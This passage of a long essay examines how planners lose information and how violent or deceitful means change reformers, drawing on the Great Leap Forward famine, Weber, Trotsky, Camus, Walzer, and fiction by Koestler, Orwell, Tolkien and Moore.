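Frightened subordinates are only one reason why planners lack information. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that some of the most useful knowledge can't reach them. In *Rationalism in Politics*, an essay published in the same year as Popper's lecture, he contrasted technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, with practical knowledge, which exists only in use. Someone who has never been in a kitchen can't learn to cook just by reading a cookbook, and only people who could already cook could write one. Oakeshott's "Rationalist" thinks technical knowledge is the only kind, so he dismisses custom as ignorance and expects every problem to have one best solution that everyone should adopt. Oakeshott also criticized Hayek, remarking that a plan to resist all planning belongs to the same style of politics.

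The American political scientist James C. Scott showed how governments can destroy practical knowledge without noticing. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he argues that officials can tax and direct only what they can see, so they impose surnames, standard measures and straight boundaries. In his opening example, German foresters who wanted a predictable supply of timber began in the late eighteenth century to replace mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well, partly because it lived off the soil the old forest had built up. Later crops did much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy.

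The foresters who planted spruce weren't trying to perfect society. Scott thinks simplification becomes a catastrophe when it is combined with officials' exaggerated faith in scientific design, an authoritarian state to impose it, and a population too weak to resist. He and Oakeshott can make local custom sound wiser than it sometimes is. Villagers have often been wrong about what causes disease, and vaccination campaigns have saved millions of people by applying a standard rule everywhere. But a health service still has to listen to its patients to find out if the vaccine is making them ill.

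### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

Popper warned in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that even a benevolent dictator would have trouble finding out whether his measures were working, because people would be afraid to complain. The worst case on record began thirteen years later, when the Chinese government launched the Great Leap Forward.

Mao Zedong announced in November 1957 that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. The campaign that followed, the Great Leap Forward, was meant to turn the country into "a Communist paradise", according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Officials merged farms into huge communes, and about 41 million people left agriculture within a year, many of them to make iron and steel. Mao promoted enthusiasts and punished officials who urged caution.

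*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials then competed to exaggerate their harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a record wheat harvest, and others hurried to beat it. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield equivalent to about 450 tonnes per hectare. Chinese farmers today average about seven. All 22 provinces for which the paper has figures exaggerated their total harvest that year. Shandong reported about four times what it had grown, and Jilin, which exaggerated least, added 13%.

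The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was false. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, reduced the reported total to allow for exaggeration. He estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million. Alexander reports in *The Great Famine* that the party's central committee announced 375 million in December, twice the previous year's harvest. A boss who knows how much his subordinates exaggerate can correct for it and lose nothing. Mao and his colleagues corrected too little because they wanted the reports to be true. Mao began to worry about having too much grain and proposed planting less, and the area under grain fell by almost a tenth in 1959.

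Fan and colleagues give these figures for the years that followed:

| Year | Grain harvest | What the state did | Deaths above the normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 200 million tonnes | Believed it was at least 375 million | Up to 1 million |
| 1959 | Down 15% | Took more grain than in 1958 and exported 4.16 million tonnes | 4.08 million |
| 1960 | Down more than 15% again | Took slightly less and exported about 2.7 million tonnes | 10.12 million |
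| 1961 | Beginning to recover | Cut its demands and imported 5.81 million tonnes | About 2 million |

The state's grain purchases turned a bad harvest into a famine. Fan and colleagues give two figures for their rise in 1959, 10% and 14.5%. Suppose the state took 30 tonnes of every 100 harvested in 1958, which is close to the real share. In 1959 it would have taken 33 or 34 tonnes from a harvest that had shrunk to 85. The countryside would have kept 51 or 52 tonnes instead of 70, a loss of more than a quarter. The grain exported in 1959 alone could have fed about 20 million people for a year on a bare ration of 200 kilograms each.

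Little could correct the mistake. The government had closed the private grain markets in 1953, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage, and the newspapers reported only successes. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the false reports. Mao purged him, and provincial officials learned not to speak out. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people died, officials persecuted peasants who failed to hand over enough grain and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard about this only in October 1960. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

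Fan and colleagues looked for evidence of when provincial officials and the national leadership learned of the famine. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. The researchers compared both decisions with the severity of the famine in each province between 1954 and 1966. Provincial officials were already selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas in 1959, but Beijing didn't start to favour those areas until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew of the famine about two years before the national leadership understood it.

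The weakness of this method is that a government that knew and didn't care would have behaved the same way. A few reports of shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. The leaders told local officials to deal with them, and some months later accepted their assurance that they had. Fourie, in *What was the Great Leap Forward?*, thinks that exports continued because Mao didn't want to admit there was a famine. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on the peasants' support and reversed most of his policies once he learned the truth. He therefore probably didn't know the famine's full scale in 1959, but he had been given reasons to ask about it and had discouraged people from telling him.

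Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely because researchers have to infer it from incomplete population records. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, which doubts the higher totals, gives the official Chinese figure as 16.5 million. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) cites demographers' estimates of 18.5 to 30 million. Published estimates range from 15 to 55 million, according to *Great Leap Forward*. Even the lowest estimate would make this one of the deadliest famines in history.

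### What the ideal adds to unchecked power

Much of this could happen under any ruler whom nobody dares to contradict. Fan and colleagues compare the Chinese officials with employees at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, whose chief executive got rid of two dissenting risk managers shortly before it collapsed in 2008. Lehman had no vision of a perfect society. But its employees could resign and the market eventually exposed its losses, whereas Chinese peasants couldn't leave their communes and no outsider could expose the false harvest reports.

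Governments without utopian aims have also let millions of people starve. An and colleagues put the deaths at 1.1 million in the Irish famine of the 1840s and 3 million in Bengal in 1943. Both famines happened under British governments that didn't have to answer to the people who were dying. Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because the government would face an angry press and then angry voters. If he is right, the absence of those checks explains why help came so late in China, whatever Mao's ideals were.

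But unchecked power can't be the whole explanation, because the same party had coped with earlier disasters. When floods ruined crops along the Yangtze in 1954, Beijing cut the grain Hubei province had to deliver from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in 0.45 million tonnes. China was already a one-party state with no private grain market. By 1959, Mao had forced his senior colleagues to confess their errors, which made him much harder to contradict, and the party had committed itself to a miracle. Since both changes came at about the same time, nobody can say exactly how much harm each did.

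The commitment to a miracle helps explain why the harvest collapsed. An and colleagues built a mathematical model of a planner who is impatient to industrialise and wrongly believes that collective farming will greatly raise yields. He moves workers off the land and takes too much grain, so the hungry peasants grow even less the following year. The belief was not absurd at the time, because harvests had risen while the party was creating the first collectives between 1953 and 1957. But the model requires only impatience and a false belief about farming, and a general who cared only about steel production could have had both.

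A general could have abandoned the communes more easily, though, because he would have been giving up only an economic policy. The party would also have had to doubt its account of where history was going. Communist doctrine also gave the party a principled reason to abolish private trade and independent newspapers, which a ruler who wants only taxes and obedience may leave alone if they don't threaten him. In 1959, rising grain prices in a village market would have revealed the shortage months before anyone in Beijing had to trust an official's report.

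## How do violent or deceitful means change those who use them?

Hayek argues that a state ends up with cruel officials because it promotes people who are already cruel, so nobody has to become worse. Other writers have argued that violence and deceit also change the people who use them. A person may grow callous or come to enjoy power over others. A movement may fill with informers and looters even though its founder remains gentle. The movement may also drift towards a different goal, or the public may come to hate the original one. Any of these can happen without the others, as when a party leader who never lies employs people who lie for him.

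### Weber's two ethics

The German sociologist Max Weber discussed how violent means affect the person, the movement and the goal in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich that he published in 1919. Germany had just lost the First World War, revolutionaries had overthrown the monarchy, and some young Germans hoped to end violence and injustice altogether.

Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the English translation) with an ethic of responsibility. People who follow the first do what is right in principle and leave the results to God. People who follow the second answer for the foreseeable results of their acts, so a responsible politician plans for a normal amount of stupidity. Weber's example of conviction is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his action will strengthen his opponents and bring more oppression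 on his own class. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity.

Weber respected people like Francis of Assisi, who lived by love and never used force. He thought a politician couldn't imitate them, because a politician who won't resist evil by force is responsible when evil wins. To be consistent, followers of the ethic of conviction should reject every morally dangerous means. But Weber observed that people who have just preached love against violence often call for "the last violent deed", which is supposed to bring about a world without violence. He compared them with the officers who had told German soldiers before every offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. Someone who hates all violence can accept one more act of it if she believes it will be the last, and her hatred then becomes a reason to use as much violence as that act requires.

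The playwright Ernst Toller, who had known Weber in Heidelberg, came back from the trenches a pacifist. In April 1919 he became a leader of the short-lived Bavarian soviet republic and commanded troops in its defence. He refused to have captured officers shot. But at the end of the month, a few days after he resigned his command, Red soldiers in Munich shot ten hostages in a school. Government forces then took the city and killed several hundred people. Weber testified at Toller's trial that he was sincere.

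### Why a pure leader is not enough

Toller's decency did not save the hostages, and Weber had explained in the lecture why a leader's decency might not be enough. Anyone who wants to establish absolute justice by force needs followers, and he has to reward them or they will stop working for him. In a class war the rewards are partly material, such as loot and power, and partly emotional, such as revenge and the pleasure of feeling morally superior to an enemy. What the leader achieves therefore depends on his followers' motives, which Weber called "predominantly base". Some followers must honestly believe in the cause, but Weber doubted that believers were ever a majority.

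Suppose a leader has 1,000 armed followers, of whom 200 would fight for the cause alone and 800 expect revenge or loot. If he forbids revenge and looting, he keeps only the 200, and a rival who allows both takes over the other 800. There is no less looting, and he has lost most of his influence over it. If he gives the 800 what they want, he can stay honest and kind himself, but his movement will loot and take revenge. Weber added that after victory a crusader's followers easily become ordinary seekers of jobs and favours who keep repeating the old slogans.

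Weber offered no evidence that most followers have base motives, and one of his examples suggests that the kind of reward matters. He said Abraham Lincoln could win the presidency only because he had a party machine whose members obeyed blindly. Many of them wanted government jobs, and Lincoln gave out many post office jobs and still ended slavery. A movement that can reward its followers with salaries, land or votes has less need to offer them revenge, but revolutionaries in a civil war often have little else to give.

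### Trotsky and Dewey

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the Russian civil war, wrote *Their Morals and Ours* in exile in Mexico, while Stalin was having Trotsky's old comrades shot after show trials. The essay, published in the June 1938 issue of the American Marxist monthly *The New International*, answered critics who blamed Stalin's terror on the methods of the early Bolsheviks.

Trotsky accepted that only an end can justify a means, but he added that the end needs justifying too. His ultimate end was to increase human power over nature and abolish the power of people over one another. He would allow only means that lead to that end, so he held that a revolutionary party must not set some workers against others, teach them to worship leaders, or try to make them happy without their participation. He called deceiving the masses the greatest of crimes. He opposed assassinating individual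 officials in ordinary times, believing that a lone killer can't replace a mass movement, but he thought blowing up General Franco during the Spanish civil war would make perfect sense.

Trotsky's hardest case was his own 1919 decree, which introduced the taking of Red Army commanders' relatives as hostages to deter the commanders from treachery. He took full responsibility for it. He wrote that it had led to hardly any executions, and that hundreds of thousands of people would have lived if the revolution had been less generous from the start. To critics who said that Stalin did the same thing, he replied that a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to chain a slave is not the moral equal of a slave who uses them to break the chains.

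The American philosopher John Dewey had recently chaired a commission that cleared Trotsky of the charges against him in Moscow. In *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, and he too rejected eternal moral truths. But he noticed that "end" can mean either the result people actually get or the result they have in mind, which is only an idea that guides their choices. People who judge means by their actual results have to keep checking what those results are, while those who judge by the result they have in mind can skip the checking because they already know that their intentions are good.

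Dewey thought Trotsky had slipped from the first meaning into the second. Trotsky deduced the rules of revolutionary morality from the laws of social development, and above all from the class struggle, "this law of all laws". Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and then sees no need to examine any more patients. Even if class struggle is a law of history, it won't necessarily lead to human freedom. People can also carry it on in many ways, and the law gives them no basis for choosing among them.

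To judge the hostage decree by Dewey's approach, Trotsky would have to find out how many commanders stayed loyal because of it, and whether better treatment would have kept them loyal. He would also have to count the precedent among the consequences, since twenty years later Stalin was threatening the families of Soviet diplomats to make them come home. Trotsky offered almost no evidence on these questions and justified the decree by which side had issued it. A Marxist can fairly reply that nobody can predict consequences without relying on some general law, and that Marx drew his from a study of history. But anyone who draws a law from past cases still has to check whether it holds in the next one.

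### What Serge saw in the movement

Victor Serge had worked for the Bolsheviks, and Stalin had deported him to the Urals for his opposition. He was translating Trotsky's essay when he wrote *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours* in 1940. He admired Trotsky and agreed with him about the hypocrisy of conventional morality, but he thought Trotsky wrote like someone who feels he owns the truth. Serge argued that people who feel this way come to despise anyone who disagrees, and then see no reason to let others be wrong. He saw this intolerance as the germ of a totalitarian mentality, and thought it was much older than Stalin's rule.

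Serge's best evidence is a habit of speech. In 1928 the party's interrogators told members of the opposition that they were "subjectively" sincere revolutionaries but were "objectively" helping the enemy. This reasoning allowed people to condemn someone whose honesty they didn't doubt. Trotsky was a victim of it, yet he kept using it long after he had lost all his power. He accused Andrés Nin, a Spanish Marxist who had declined his advice, of treason in the "objective" sense. Stalin's agents murdered Nin and then called him a traitor too. Serge's account suggests that a movement can pass on a bad habit even to the members it expels.

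Serge also described how such means damaged the goal. From about 1919 the Bolsheviks imprisoned Russian anarchists as a matter of policy, whether or not they had taken up arms. Most politically active Spanish workers belonged to the anarchist tradition, and many came to hate everything Marxist. Serge wrote that this hatred still prevented Nin's party from working sincerely with the anarchists in the Spanish civil war, although both were enemies of Stalin. Weber had warned that people who pursue an ultimate good without regard to consequences may discredit it "for generations".

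None of this shows that violence alone was to blame. In *Our Morals and Theirs*, the anarchist writer Wayne Price attributes Stalinism to the Bolsheviks' certainty that they knew the final truth and to the party dictatorship they set up, not to the revolution itself. Certainty, dictatorship and civil war all came to Russia within a few months, so their effects there are hard to separate.

### Violence that outlasts its purpose

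Hannah Arendt thought that violence tends to escape its users' control, whatever they believe. In *Reflections on Violence* (The New York Review of Books, 1969), she wrote that the means of violence always threaten to overwhelm the end. Nobody can predict the result of a political act as reliably as a carpenter can predict the table he is making, because other people will react to the act. Arendt concluded that violence is rational only when it has short-term goals. Near the end of the essay, she calls it a better weapon for reformers than for revolutionaries, and gives the example of the French student riots of 1968, which won a reform of the universities. If violence doesn't succeed quickly, she thought, it spreads through the whole society, and the most likely result is "a more violent world".

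Arendt's standard case of justified violence was self-defence, in which the danger is present and the end is immediate. In a passage that Bernstein quotes in *Violence*, she says that the justification for violence becomes less plausible the further away its end is. She also says that nobody questions violence in self-defence. Bernstein disputes this, and he has a point, because governments that attack their neighbours usually claim to be defending themselves.

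Arendt claimed that violence usually makes the world more violent, but she didn't survey any cases to show this, and there are large exceptions. The Allies killed millions of people in Germany and Japan during the Second World War, and both countries have been unusually peaceful since. But the Allies were fighting for a surrender, and when they got it they stopped bombing and sent most of their soldiers home. People fighting for a world without oppression have no such clear point at which to stop.

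The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had already made the opposing case in *Humanism and Terror* (1947), partly in reply to Arthur Koestler's novel about Rubashov, an old Bolshevik who confesses to crimes he did not commit. Merleau-Ponty pointed out that the liberal countries condemning Soviet violence were fighting colonial wars and using the police against strikers. He argued that someone who refuses all violence leaves this violence in place, and often benefits from it. He wrote that we can choose only "between different kinds of violence", and that we should prefer a kind that will eventually end itself. At the time he thought Soviet communism might still be that kind, but by 1955 he had given up on it.

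Merleau-Ponty was right that refusing to fight can lead to deaths, but whether fighting saves lives depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a regime kills 1,000 people a year and an uprising against it would kill 20,000. If the killing then stops, the uprising will have saved as many lives as it took after 20 years. If the new government keeps a secret police that kills 500 people a year, reaching that point will take 40 years. If the secret police kill 1,000 a year, the uprising will never save as many lives as it took. Arendt worries that people who have learned to govern by killing won't stop. Merleau-Ponty's argument therefore works only if she is wrong in the case at hand, and the leaders of an uprising have strong motives to believe she is.

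### Dirty hands

Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands* (1948) is about a leader who uses bad means for a good reason and succeeds. Hoederer runs a Communist party in an imaginary East European country during the Second World War. He wants to share power with the party's enemies, because a civil war would kill far more people, and he is prepared to lie to his own members about it. A rival faction sends Hugo, a young intellectual from a rich family, to work as his secretary and kill him. Hugo asks what use it is to fight for people's freedom if you despise them enough to fill their heads with lies. Hoederer answers that he did not invent lying and will lie when he has to. He says he has plunged his hands "in filth and blood", and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?"

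Hugo comes to like Hoederer and can't shoot him. Then he finds his wife in Hoederer's arms and shoots him. When Hugo gets out of prison two years later, the party has adopted Hoederer's policy and made him a hero, and it wants Hugo to forget why he was sent. Hugo insists that he killed for a political reason and walks out to face the party's gunmen.

Most audiences prefer Hoederer, who is warm and practical, to Hugo, who cares a great deal about his own purity. But Trotsky would have had to agree with Hugo that the party should not lie to the workers. Hoederer's policy of deception also helps explain how the party can later rewrite the story of his death.

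The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* credits the American political theorist Michael Walzer with taking the phrase from Sartre and using it to name a philosophical problem. Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. As soon as he arrives in the colony, the police ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel, who probably knows where his comrades have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, due to go off within a day. The politician orders the torture even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

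Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing and is also guilty of a moral crime. Many utilitarians call this a contradiction. In their view, if torturing the man was the best choice, the politician did nothing wrong and may even be proud of making a hard decision. They see moral rules only as summaries of what has usually worked, so someone with a good reason to break one has nothing to feel guilty about.

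Walzer replies that when we break a moral rule for a good reason, we don't act as if the rule had disappeared. We make excuses as well as giving reasons, and an excuse admits a fault. He also mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who justifiably breaks a rule may still owe reparations. If I break down a stranger's door to phone for an ambulance, I am right to do it, but I should still pay for the door. The tortured man has a much larger claim of the same kind, and a politician who thinks his hands are clean won't notice it.

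### Guilt as a restraint and as a licence

Walzer also describes a candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local boss. His supporters want the deal made, and they want him to be the one who makes it because he hates doing so. Someone who expects to feel guilty has a reason to look for another way first and to stop as soon as he can. Some utilitarians also value guilt for this reason. But Walzer points out that guilt has this effect only on people who believe they really are guilty, so a politician who learned that his guilt was merely a useful feeling would feel less of it.

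Guilt can also make the next crime easier. Walzer sees this danger in Weber's ideal politician, who knowingly gives up his soul to do good. He suffers, but he alone decides how much, and we may suspect him of enjoying it or faking it. Walzer adds that we don't want to be ruled by people who have lost their souls, partly because they have nothing left to lose. Macbeth says he has waded so far into blood that going back would be as tiresome as going on. The Grand Inquisitor, too, treats his own unhappiness as part of what other people's happiness requires.

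Perpetrators can even take pride in how much their violence makes them suffer. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals in 1943 that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had remained decent, which he called a glorious page in their history. Arendt later wrote that Himmler's trick was to turn his men's pity for their victims towards themselves, so that they thought about how heavy their task was instead of what they were doing to people. On the left, W. H. Auden called for "the conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder" in his poem "Spain" (1937). George Orwell objected that only someone to whom murder was "at most a word" could have written that line, and Auden later changed it.

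Merleau-Ponty's account of guilt is especially convenient for a revolutionary. As Walzer describes it, the leader feels guilty because he can't be sure that his crime will succeed, and he can stop feeling guilty if it does. Walzer calls this "delayed utilitarianism" and says that history has no power to forgive anyone. Guilt of this kind need not stop the leader from acting, just as anxiety doesn't stop a gambler from betting. A revolutionary who expects a perfect society in the distant future won't live to see the result, so he can postpone the question of his guilt until after his death.

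Guilt seems to restrain people when they feel it in advance, about a particular victim, and when somebody else can hold them to account. Walzer recommends that society both honour and punish a leader who does wrong for good reasons, but he admits that nobody is in a position to carry out the punishment. The emergency in his example also lasts only a day, while a leader who is trying to abolish evil faces one every day. Such a leader may feel sincerely guilty each time and still end up running a torture chamber.

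### Camus and the children in the carriage

In February 1905 a young Russian poet called Ivan Kaliayev waited with a bomb for the carriage of Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle. When it came, he saw the duke's wife and young niece and nephew inside and let it pass. Albert Camus put the incident at the centre of his play *The Just Assassins* (1949).

In the play, Stepan, who has been through a tsarist prison, is furious. He says that thousands of Russian children will starve because the group has spared two, and that the revolution will triumph only when its members stop being sentimental about children. Dora, who makes the bombs, answers that on that day the whole human race will hate the revolution. Her objection is about the goal, while Kaliayev's is about himself and the movement. He says he hears a new despotism in Stepan's words, one that would make him a murderer when he is trying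 to bring justice. He won't strike living people for the sake of a distant city he can't be sure of. The rest of the group agree with him.

Stepan's calculation wrongly assumes that sparing the children means sparing the duke. Kaliayev killed the duke two days later, when the duke was travelling without his family, so holding back delayed the group by only two days. Camus therefore gave his hero a fairly easy test. If the duke had always taken the children with him, Kaliayev would have had to choose between killing them and giving up.

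Camus argued in *The Rebel* (1951) that a rebel who kills contradicts the idea that made him rebel. A slave who suddenly refuses an order is telling his master that there is a limit nobody may cross, and he claims this for all human beings, including the master. Camus did not rule out killing altogether. Kaliayev and his friends thought it was both necessary and inexcusable, and they expected to pay for it with their own lives. Later revolutionaries forgot the limit and appealed to history to excuse their killing. Camus allowed that an end may justify the means, but he asked what would justify the end. He answered that the means would, whereas Trotsky, who had asked the same question earlier, had answered that the liberation of humanity would.

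The claim that the means justify the end can't be literally true, since people can pursue a vicious goal through honest speeches and fair elections. It works better as a test of whether people mean what they say. Nobody can inspect the free society that a movement promises, but anyone can see how the movement treats prisoners now. Critics close to Sartre complained in 1952 that Camus wanted to keep his hands clean by standing outside history. That is unfair to a man who admired the assassin Kaliayev, but Camus says very little about what people should do when every effective means is morally unacceptable.

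Kaliayev's readiness to die is a weaker safeguard than Camus supposed. One death can't make up for ten, and suicide bombers accept their own deaths without sparing any children. Kaliayev's refusal to bomb the grand duke's carriage when there were children in it did more to limit the harm than his death on the gallows. His scruples didn't protect his movement either. Secrecy kept the members of his organisation from checking up on one another, and in 1908 they learned that Yevno Azef, who ran its assassinations, had been paid by the tsar's police all along, even while he helped to plan the grand duke's killing.

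## What happens in modern fiction when a reformer gains total power?

Camus's Kaliayev and his friends never came to power, so nobody can say how they would have used it. Other modern writers have given their reformers a state, a magic ring or a notebook that kills, and imagined what might follow. Koestler's reformer is sincere, Orwell's isn't, and Tolkien's is wise enough to refuse the ring. Alan Moore lets his reformer's plan succeed, and Iain M. Banks describes a utopia that most readers would be glad to live in.

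### Rubashov and his own rule

Arthur Koestler left the Communist Party in 1938, during the Moscow trials, where old Bolsheviks confessed to absurd crimes. In his novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940), the secret police of an unnamed country arrest Rubashov, a veteran revolutionary, and demand that he confess to plotting against its dictator. He is innocent of the plot, but in his cell he remembers the harm he has done. *Logic Alone, All Love Laid by* (Chhabra, 2019) recounts that Rubashov expelled a loyal comrade in Germany for departing from the party line and broke an anti-fascist boycott to protect his country's oil deals. He also let his secretary, who was his lover, be executed because he thought the cause needed him alive.

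Rubashov's first interrogator, Ivanov, is an old friend. Ivanov argues that there are only two kinds of ethics, one that holds the individual sacred and one that lets the community sacrifice him whenever its aim requires it. Rubashov, who has sacrificed individuals all his life, is now the one to be sacrificed. "Our positions might equally be reversed," Ivanov says, in a line that *Two "Last Men in Europe"* (Hruby, 1991) singles out, and the party soon shoots him for trying to save Rubashov's life. His successor, Gletkin, keeps Rubashov awake under bright lights and asks for the confession as a last service to the party. A tsarist officer in the next cell taps through the wall that honour means doing what you think right. Rubashov taps back that it means being useful without fuss. Because he believes this, he has no grounds for refusing Gletkin, and he confesses.

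In his review of the novel, *For what am I fighting?*, Orwell (1941) wrote that Rubashov had long ago forfeited any right to protest against torture and organised lying. It would be hypocritical of Rubashov to complain, but Gletkin still wrongs him, just as someone who robs a thief wrongs the thief. Rubashov can't see this because he judges acts only by whether they serve the revolution. Avishai, in *What 'Darkness At Noon' Tells Us About Our Current Political Moment*, describes Rubashov's torment as a fear that his acts were immoral *because* they were ineffectual. If the revolution had made people free and prosperous, Rubashov would have had no doubts about his secretary's death.

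Koestler's novel is weaker as an explanation of the real trials. Adam Kirsch, in a review excerpted by Book Marks, thinks the defendants confessed largely from terror and exhaustion, and Chhabra points out that even Gletkin credits the lights and the lack of sleep. Goldman (1941), a Trotskyist opponent of Stalin, objected on different grounds, asking whether anyone in Lenin's party had ever suggested that a member confess to invented crimes for the party's sake. Perhaps nobody had, but the Bolsheviks staged a show trial of their socialist rivals in 1922, while Lenin was alive, and several of the accused were cooperating with the prosecution.

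In *Koestler's Dilemmas*, Merleau-Ponty objected that Rubashov is a poor Marxist. For Marx, history worked through human purposes, whereas Rubashov treats it as an outside force whose verdict he has to accept. That is a fair defence of Marx, but many party members did reason like Rubashov.

Koestler came close to saying that every revolution must end in interrogations like those Gletkin conducts in *Darkness at Noon*. Orwell resisted this conclusion in his essay "Arthur Koestler". He suggested that socialism might aim to make the world better rather than perfect, and wrote that "All revolutions are failures, but they are not all the same failure."

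### O'Brien and power for its own sake

Five years later Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which the rulers have no ideal left to betray. O'Brien, a member of the ruling Party's inner circle, is holding Winston Smith, a minor official who hates the Party. He tortures Winston with a machine that causes pain and asks him why the Party wants power. Winston gives the answer he thinks O'Brien wants, that most people are too weak for freedom and the Party does evil so that they can be happy. O'Brien turns up the pain and tells him this is stupid. He says "the object of power is power", meaning that the Party wants it for its own sake.

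In *The Unfuture of Utopia* (1949), the American critic Philip Rahv recognised Winston's wrong answer as a fair summary of Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor. O'Brien rejects the idea of a ruler who does terrible things out of love for humanity. He says that the Nazis and the Russian Communists used similar methods but lacked the courage to admit their motives, and pretended, or perhaps even believed, that paradise was near. If O'Brien is right, the tragic idealist is at best self-deceived, and the sensible precaution is to look for people who crave power, whatever they promise.

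Rahv thought O'Brien was right about total power but unconvincing as a person. He argued that no ruling group could live for long with the knowledge that it wants power for its own sake. Evil needs noble justifications far more than good does, so real inquisitors have to believe that their power serves some higher end. Orwell's defenders can point to "doublethink", the Party's trained ability to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, but a Party member who uses it does believe in the higher end, as Rahv said he must. Rahv's argument also makes a tyrant's sincerity harder to interpret, because he may have sought power to serve his ideal, or he may have come to believe in the ideal because he needed a reason to keep power.

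Winston isn't innocent either. Earlier, O'Brien poses as a leader of the resistance and asks him and his lover Julia what they would do to bring down the Party. Winston agrees that he would throw acid in a child's face. When he later claims under torture to be morally superior to the Party, O'Brien plays him a recording of the earlier conversation. Hruby concludes that a revolution made by such means can only produce a similar tyranny. "Only" is too strong, since Winston never gets the chance to do what he agreed to. But he hates the Party so much that he no longer sets limits on what he would do to destroy it.

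Orwell told an American trade unionist in 1949 that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was not an attack on socialism or on the Labour Party, which he supported. The critic Philip Rahv recommended the novel especially to liberals who still thought absolute power was a blessing once "our own people" held it.

### Why Gandalf refuses the Ring

In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55), two characters with good motives refuse power. Sauron, the Dark Lord, has put much of his strength into a ring that lets a strong enough owner dominate other minds. Frodo, a hobbit who has inherited it, offers it to the wizard Gandalf, who refuses in alarm. Gandalf says that the Ring would reach his heart through pity for the weak and the wish for strength to do good. When Frodo offers it to the elf queen Galadriel, she admits that she has long wanted it and imagines herself in Sauron's place. She cries, "All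 shall love me and despair!" (quoted in Valar Guild's *Shades of Evil*), but then declines the Ring.

In *A Tolkien Scholar Examines the Nature of Evil in the One Ring*, Shippey says that the Ring gets hold of people through their own impulses, including those towards pity and justice. A kind owner is therefore no safer than a cruel one. Tolkien (1951), in *Letter to Milton Waldman, publisher, 1951*, linked the desire for power to "making the will more quickly effective". He also traced great evil to the wish to benefit the world "speedily and according to the benefactor's own plans", in a passage of the letter quoted in *Introduction to The Waldman Letter (Letter 131)*. A benefactor who is in a hurry and won't change his plans has no time to persuade people and can't let them refuse, so he has to overrule them.

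*Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963* (Tolkien, 1963) describes what would have happened if Tolkien's heroes had taken the Ring. Galadriel or the elf lord Elrond would have built an empire with obedient generals and engines of war, as Sauron did. Frodo would have needed a long time to master the Ring, and for much of it his commands would still have seemed good to him. Only Gandalf might have beaten Sauron face to face, and he "would have been far worse than Sauron". He would have gone on ordering everything for his subjects' benefit, according to his own considerable wisdom.

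Tolkien gave his reason in a margin note that the online commentator Jason Baker quotes. Sauron left good clearly distinguishable from evil, whereas Gandalf "would have made good detestable". Sauron's slaves know they have an enemy and can still picture a better life to fight for. Gandalf's subjects would hear the words "justice" and "mercy" every time he forced them to do something, and might come to hate both. It is plausible that Gandalf's rule would do more harm to people's ideas of right and wrong, but not that it would cause more suffering, since a slave in one of Sauron's mines would surely prefer Gandalf.

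Gandalf and Galadriel can also refuse the Ring without giving up the war, because Frodo can defeat Sauron by throwing it into the volcano where it was made. The plan nearly fails, since Frodo claims the Ring at the last moment and it is destroyed only because the creature Gollum bites it from his hand and falls in. If nobody could have destroyed the Ring, refusing to use it would probably have meant losing the war. But Tolkien didn't think that using it would have ended the danger. In a foreword quoted in Daily Kos' *JRR Tolkien SLAMS the Post War World* (2014), he imagined his heroes behaving like the powers in a real war. They would have enslaved Sauron with the Ring and occupied his fortress, and a rival wizard would soon have made a Great Ring of his own.

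### Ozymandias and his secret

In *Watchmen* (1986–87), a comic by the writer Alan Moore and the artist Dave Gibbons, the former costumed hero Adrian Veidt, who calls himself Ozymandias, believes that the United States and the Soviet Union are about to fight a nuclear war. He fakes an alien attack on New York that kills millions of people. His plan apparently works, and the two governments make peace to face the imaginary enemy. His old colleagues learn of the plan only after he has carried it out. Most of them agree to keep quiet, because the war may come after all if they expose him. Rorschach, a brutal vigilante who insists that evil must be punished whatever the consequences, refuses. Dr Manhattan, the only one with superhuman powers, kills him to protect the secret.

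Veidt then asks Dr Manhattan whether he did the right thing, since "it all worked out in the end". Dr Manhattan answers that nothing ever ends, and leaves the Earth. The comic ends a few pages later, as an assistant at a right-wing newspaper reaches towards a pile of papers that includes Rorschach's journal, which contains his suspicions of Veidt.

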